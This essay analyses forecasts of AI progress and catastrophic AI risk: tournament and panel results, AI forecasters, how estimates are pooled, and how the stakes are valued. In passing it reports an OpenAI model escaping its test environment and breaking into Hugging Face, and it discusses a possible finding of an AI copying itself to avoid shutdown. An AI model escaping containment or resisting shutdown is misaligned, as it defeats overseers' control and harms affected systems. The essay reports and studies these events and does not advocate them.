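Artificial intelligence has changed far faster than borders, and most forecasters have underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Some were experts in those fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with top records of accuracy in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

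Four of the results concerned what AI models could do. Domain experts had given those results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, for Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. The four misses are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be, because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models.

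The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as averaging did in Tetlock's long-range study.

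Since mid-2025 the institute has questioned the same people repeatedly, in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), because a single tournament can't show how forecasters respond to surprises. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For a quantity such as a test score, panellists give a median, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasons in writing. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

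The first LEAP report made the easy mistake of presenting a forecast of a vote share as a probability. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the closest to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, although she is also sure that most of the panel will choose something else. Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute rewrote the passage as a forecast of votes.

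### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP also asked when AI would solve one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved prize problems, an event with a much clearer outcome. In 2000 the institute offered prizes for solving seven of the most important open problems in mathematics, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years (Todd, 2026). According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, though a quarter of the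 experts gave at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%.

If the solution holds, the LEAP experts' 20% for 2030 scores 0.64, their 60% for 2040 scores 0.16, and the 5% from the summer scores 0.90. LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy than the survey's, because it counted a solution in which AI gave substantial help.

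The LEAP forecast for 2030 could have been reasonable, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The 2054 estimate looks worse. A researcher who gave even odds of a solution by 2054, and thought it equally likely in each year until it came, would have given about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. The outcome favours someone who gave even odds by 2026 over that researcher by about 11 to 1. The summer forecast is perhaps the most worrying, because the event was only months away and a long horizon can't explain the miss.

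Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had himself put the chance at only 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Many others probably assumed the same, and if so, the opinions of a thousand researchers amounted to far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

### The 2026 scorecard

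Todd's comparison covers about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Some of the clearest cases appear below, along with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030 | 75% (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
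| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median LEAP expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

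The length of a software task here is the time it takes a human expert. The panel gave its forecast in April and May 2026, and within weeks a model had almost reached the panel's year-end figure.

In Todd's judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had considered extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

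Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. While scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he should have expected a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he expected a rise to about 12%.

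Scoring forecasts before their dates pass is biased towards finding those that were too slow. By October 2026, progress could already have exceeded a forecast for 2030, but a forecast that expected too much could not be proved wrong until its date passed. This bias can't explain all the misses, because forecasters also underestimated AI in forecasts that had run their full term, namely those of AI use at work and the tournament's resolved questions on AI benchmarks.

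The forecasts of slow economic effects are just as important. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. A test score depends only on the model, while AI's economic effects also depend on how quickly companies and their customers change what they do. Someone who doubled every forecast about AI would have done well on mathematics and badly on employment.

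LEAP's panellists have begun to adjust their forecasts. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, raised their average by about twice as much.

### AI systems as forecasters

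AI systems now make forecasts too, and on short-range questions they do nearly as well as the best people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests them on events that haven't happened yet. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 the best language model in the test had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

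The gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether the top system, from Cassi AI, was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to show a real difference. On questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

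Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas in teams they normally work differently and forecast better. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it has identified a real weakness in the comparison.

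Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the current market price, which they receive with market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared entrants' scores with the score they would have got by repeating the price. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had demonstrably beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median had not either. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than that both stay close to a price set by other people.

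The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by running live contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026 the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 1.25 points in spring, but the margin of error ranged from a 4.87-point win for the professionals to a 2.37-point win for the bots (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points, a statistically significant result. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

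de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains the improvement mainly by speed. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can replace guesses with records. That advantage is smallest where no records exist.

### From months to decades

The questions in the spring 2026 contest all had answers within five months. A government deciding how much to spend on guarding against a catastrophe needs forecasts that look decades ahead, usually about something that has never happened. It also needs to know what its spending would change.

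It is not yet clear whether people who forecast accurately over months also do so over decades. In Tetlock's study, the people who did better at five years on nuclear proliferation also did better at twenty-five. But in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with their views of the long-run risks to humanity, so their records can't yet show whose estimates to trust. No AI system has a 25-year record, and testing today's systems on old questions is difficult because their training data may contain the answers.

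Choosing a remedy requires a *conditional* forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. The rule for the dam needed r, the fraction of the risk that a repair removes, and estimating r means comparing what happens with the repair to what happens without it. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought the best systems were still behind top superforecasters.

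Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Owners tend to repair dams that already look weak, so repaired dams may fail more often than others, even though each repair made its dam safer. The owner wants a *causal* forecast, which compares the same dam with and without the work. The institute is studying the difference between the two kinds of forecast with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision, play it out many times and count the results. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the experiment may show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to causal ones.

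Nobody can replay history to check a forecast of nuclear war. In 1997, Tetlock asked proliferation specialists and other forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better score, but a single attack would have put the others ahead. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which had the better record doesn't narrow the range. Tetlock and colleagues add that the true risk in those 25 years could have been 5% a year or a billion times less. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through them without an attack.

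## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and why do forecasters disagree?

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from about 0.1% to 70%, but the forecasters were often answering different questions. Some meant the death of every human being, others the death of one in ten, and others a large enough financial loss. Some looked only as far as 2030, while others gave no date.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the most consistent definition of catastrophe. It counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute used this threshold in its 2022 tournament, whose AI results Hadshar helped to summarise, and again in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers that wave. A third set of figures comes from AI systems. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*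 (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard showing the median forecast of four leading models.

Other researchers asked about different events. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The group figures below are medians, except those from the MIT study, which are means.

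| Date | Who | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament's AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament's superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | Tournament's AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament's superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
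| 2023 | "Concerned" group of 11 | AI causes extinction or a collapse without recovery | 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 | "Sceptical" group of 11 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| By 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | No date | 10–25% |
| Late 2025 | MIT study's experts | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
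| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| September 2026 | Four AI models (AIRO) | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| November 2026 | 241 language models | The same as for the AI researchers | No date | 10% |

Experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but the two panels contained different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP, the 2026 panel, recruited more widely. Its ninth wave closed a few weeks before an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so those forecasts can't reflect that incident.

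AIRO's models made their forecasts in September, after the break-in. Their figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

No newer survey of AI researchers gives a comparable probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone could hold that view whether they put the probability at 1% or 50%.

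### How the definition changes the number

Killing 10% of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths. The MIT study set its threshold at about 1 million deaths, or $100 billion in losses even if nobody died. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005. So it is not surprising that the MIT experts gave 21.5% for 2030 while LEAP's gave 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues point out this difference, noting that earlier tournaments with a much higher threshold produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year.

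LEAP allows a cleaner comparison because the same experts estimated the chances of both a larger and a smaller catastrophe. They gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050, and a 62% chance that it would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by then.

News reports can leave out how a study defines catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the MIT result as a "one-in-five chance" that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions. That description omits that an expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Adding the study's risks together would also be a mistake. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one reaching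 that level would be 85% or more, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they are probably correlated and that nobody estimated the combined risk.

Estimates by well-known individuals are even harder to compare because they refer to different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as referring to a disaster "on the scale of human civilization", but the Forecasting Research Institute, which is usually careful about definitions, has described his 25% as a chance of human extinction. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

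The highest estimates are conditional or have no time limit. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought those conditions had an even chance of holding, and that there was no danger otherwise, his overall figure would be 35%, or 7% if he thought they had a one in ten chance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

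### Wording, anchoring and who answers

The form of the question can change the answer enormously, even when the event is the same. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also asked members of the public about human extinction. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events. People who have never thought about such a risk seem to pick a number that looks small on whatever scale they are given, such as 5% on a percentage scale.

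This is called *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Experts may do it too. The tournament's background reading listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. That gave participants without a firm opinion an obvious figure to stay near, though nobody knows how much it affected the results.

Critics have made a similar complaint about the survey of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The survey's organisers reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that they tried four wordings, three of which gave a median of 5% and the other 10%. These answers varied less than the public's, but the wording that produced 10% asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control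 AI. That is one of several ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with settled views would not have given the narrower event the higher number. The median was 5% whether the question set a limit of a hundred years or no limit at all.

The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The Harvard survey also asked about "unimpeded" AI progress, offered ranges to choose from, and came more than two years later, so it's impossible to say how much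 each difference contributed.

Language models' estimates vary far less than researchers' estimates. The middle 90% of Kauk's models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. But the models were trained on much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasts. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgements. The same doubt applies to AIRO, whose four models were probably trained on many of the human forecasts that people would like to use them to check. More expensive models in Kauk's study gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which might reflect better understanding or just differences in training.

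### The adversarial collaboration

Forecasters who agree on what counts as a catastrophe can still disagree about its probability because they have different beliefs about the world. LEAP suggests that the speed of AI progress is one source of disagreement. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI systems are still only capable assistants in 2030, and at 5% if by then they match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

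*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the other reasons forecasters disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

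The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these small changes were not due to the arguments they had heard.

The institute found little sign that the two groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics doubted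 that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought it would remain difficult to kill everyone, and expected society to respond better to the danger.

These differences reflected two starting points: the sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants with what has happened to other large animals since humans arrived on their continents. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Another agreed, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably weak. Both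 are fair points about where to start, but neither shows who is right about AI.

One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that the answer would close the gap by about 5% on average, or roughly one percentage point. An invented example shows why the figure is so small:

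| | Chance of the finding | Risk if testers find it | Risk if they don't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 50% | 23% | 17% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

If the testers find the ability, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the concerned forecaster's rises by more points, so the gap grows from 19.9 to 22.6 percentage points. If they don't find it, the gap shrinks to about 17 points. With a 35% chance of the finding, halfway between the two forecasts, the gap narrows by just under one point on average, or 5%. Each forecaster expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so the gap can be expected to narrow only to the extent that they also disagree about the test result. The institute adds that if one question could settle a large dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

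Both groups also said they would change their minds if their peers did, which suggests that people partly take their views on AI risk from those around them. Their forecasts were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

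### Combining forecasts that disagree

A government that wants a single number from the two groups has to decide how to pool them. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The usual alternative is the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂) = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

Those odds correspond to a probability of 1.7%. If a safety programme is worth its cost only if the probability is above 5%, the government should fund it based on the first figure but not the second.

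The plain average is appropriate when one forecaster has roughly the right picture of the world and the decision-maker can't tell which. If she gives each an even chance of being right, her own probability of catastrophe is the average of 20% and 0.12%, or about 10%. That is also the number to use in an expected-value calculation, because the expected loss is then the average of the two forecasters' expected losses. The geometric mean is appropriate when forecasters share a broad picture and evidence but make separate errors in judging the odds, with each estimate as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

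The two methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both forecasters accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The concerned forecaster moves from 20% to 50% and the sceptic from 0.12% to 0.48%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 6.5%, the same as updating the earlier combined figure of 1.7%. But the average of their new probabilities is 25%, while updating the earlier average of 10% gives 31%. These differ because the evidence was more probable on the concerned forecaster's view, so the chance that her view is right should rise from 50% to 61%. Averaging the new probabilities with those updated weights also gives 31%.

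A weakness of the geometric mean is that it depends heavily on how small the smallest estimate is. If the sceptic said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the plain average would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. People whose answers can change 750,000-fold with the wording of a question can't reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

For the two groups in the collaboration, the average is the better choice, since they differed in their whole picture of the future. The equal weights are harder to defend, because they reflect the institute's decision to recruit 11 people from each side. But even someone who is 90% confident in the sceptics' picture should put the probability at about 2.1%, more than 17 times the sceptics' figure. The choice also matters within surveys. The AI researchers' median answer is 5%, while the average of the same answers is 16.2%.

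### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject all of these numbers as a basis for policy. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecast can be justified by past frequencies, a tested theory or the forecaster's record. AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class, and no equivalent of the laws of motion that let astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one, because such unlikely events happen too rarely to test their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the estimates as personal judgements expressed as numbers. They expect the numbers to be too high, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

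Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's private hunch does not qualify. They therefore favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on LEAP, and most of LEAP's questions will have answers that anyone can check.

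In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) suspects that people often exchange figures for "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for such estimates, as small talk or to attract attention. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also thinks that an accurate figure might not help. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have missed the important point, that people would want that power in laptops and games consoles. He prefers AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can compare those with events.

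The standard reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10% of Americans, about 34 million people. Valued at $10 million a life, the loss is $340 trillion. A programme that costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worth buying if the probability exceeds 0.3%. A government that accepts the other figures but turns the programme down is acting as if the probability were lower.

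This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ignoring the estimates is neutral. It also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. A government that funds only measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible will pass up others that would be worth funding at a 1% risk. That makes sense only if the probability is very low, the measures work badly or there is some other reason not to act on the probability. But the reply shows less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Turning down the programme implies only that the government puts the probability below some limit, and not even that if it doubts that the programme would remove 1% of the risk. Nor does the reply give anyone a reason to trust a survey, since a government can accept that it must act on some probability and still think that the median of 1,321 guesses is a poor estimate.

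The forecasts' unreliability matters more for some decisions than for others. For the $10 billion programme, the 2022 superforecasters' 2.1% by 2100, LEAP's 5% and AIRO's 12.3% all lead to the same choice, and even the lowest would have to be seven times too high to reverse it. If the programme cost $300 billion, the threshold would be about 9%, so LEAP's and AIRO's figures would lead to opposite choices, and nobody can currently tell which is right. The political objection would also be stronger, because a government would be asking people to give up much more on the basis of a number it couldn't justify to them.

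The reply answers Harford least well. Using the formula requires both the probability of disaster and the share of that risk a measure would remove, and none of the headline estimates includes the second. The MIT study comes closest. Its experts thought that "pragmatic" efforts by governments and companies would cut the 21.5% risk from dangerous capabilities to 12%, but Saeri and colleagues didn't define those efforts, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

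## How should the size of the stakes be measured?

The $340 trillion loss in the last example came from counting deaths and converting them into money. Counting years of life instead, or including people not yet born, would give a different total. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave probabilities of disaster that differed by a factor of about 170, but counting future people can multiply the loss by more than a million.

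### Deaths, life-years and money

Counting deaths treats every death as equally bad, while counting life-years gives more weight to the deaths of younger people. If an illness kills 1,000 people who each had ten years left, and a flood kills 1,000 children who each had seventy, the death tolls are equal but the flood takes seven times as many years of life. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, but it returned to one value for all ages in a Federal Register (2026) notice.

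Measuring stakes in money lets regulators compare deaths with property damage and with the cost of preventing either. It also reveals odd comparisons, such as the one in the MIT study's definition of catastrophe. At $10 million a death, the million deaths that qualify equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial loss that also qualifies.

That $10 million is the *value of a statistical life*. The Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, explains it with a group of 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and they could expect one fewer death:

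value of a statistical life = payment / reduction in risk = $100 / (1/100,000) = $10 million

The same division works for wages, which *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* identifies as the main source of estimates. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000, the implied value is also $10 million. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

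### Putting a price on everyone's death

The name misleads people. EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency's scientific advisers preferred the term "value of risk reduction" (EPA, 2022).

A price for small risks can't simply be scaled up to large ones. At the rate in EPA's example, each person would pay $5 million to escape a 50% chance of death, but few people have that much. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, faced this problem when he extended the value of a statistical life to a "value of statistical civilization". He took a statistical life to be worth about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and tried valuing civilisation at 1,000 times yearly consumption. If civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ending, multiplying gives a payment of five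 times everything people consume in a year, which is impossible. Weitzman's utility function, in which each dollar matters more as people get poorer, gives a payment of 83% of yearly consumption.

Straight multiplication therefore overstates what people could pay. It may still understate what would be lost, because each person's payment covers only their own risk, not the end of their country, its culture and all later generations. Weitzman hoped only to estimate the right value to within a factor of ten.

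### Counting future people

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. On a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, nearly all the harm comes from the first 99% of deaths. Parfit thought the last 1% mattered far more, because Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent every life that might have followed.

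In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom measures the stakes in expected future lives. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million.

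His largest estimate assumes that future minds will run mostly on computers spread across the accessible universe. It comes to at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives this a 1% chance of being right and considers lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low. Readers on a forum found the discrepancy in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and one joked about "a minor factor of ten billion". The error doesn't help critics of the argument, since the correct figure is larger. But if an error of that size can't affect the conclusion, the other numbers in the calculation have little effect on it either, and the huge population determines the result almost by itself.

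Using that population as a measure of loss requires several ethical assumptions. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead accepts four: that it matters whether people exist in the future, that further periods of flourishing do not add less and less value, that later benefits do not count for less, and that people should maximise expected value even in gambles with a tiny chance of success. Anyone who disagrees with one of these may reject Bostrom's conclusion without disputing his estimate of the number of lives.

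### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument and questions how long humanity can expect to survive. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and carries the same extinction risk r. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives:

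expected future = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r centuries

Humanity can expect to survive four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, which is close to many published estimates for this century, and 999 more if the risk is 0.1% per century.

A safety programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus an expected (1 − r)/r centuries after it, or 1/r centuries in total. The programme therefore adds f × r × 1/r = f centuries. Halving the risk adds half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more of it, but the expected future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

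The formula greatly reduces the result of Bostrom's Earth-only calculation. If a billion people each live for a century, there are a billion lives per century. At a 20% risk, an absolute reduction of 10⁻⁸ removes 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the risk, which is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. The results differ because Bostrom's figure assumed that ten million centuries would follow, whereas Thorstad's model allows an average of five, counting the present one.

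More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value stays constant but the 10% cut applies to every century, for ever, it is worth about half as much as the present century. In both cases the cut would be worth far more if the risk were low to begin with.

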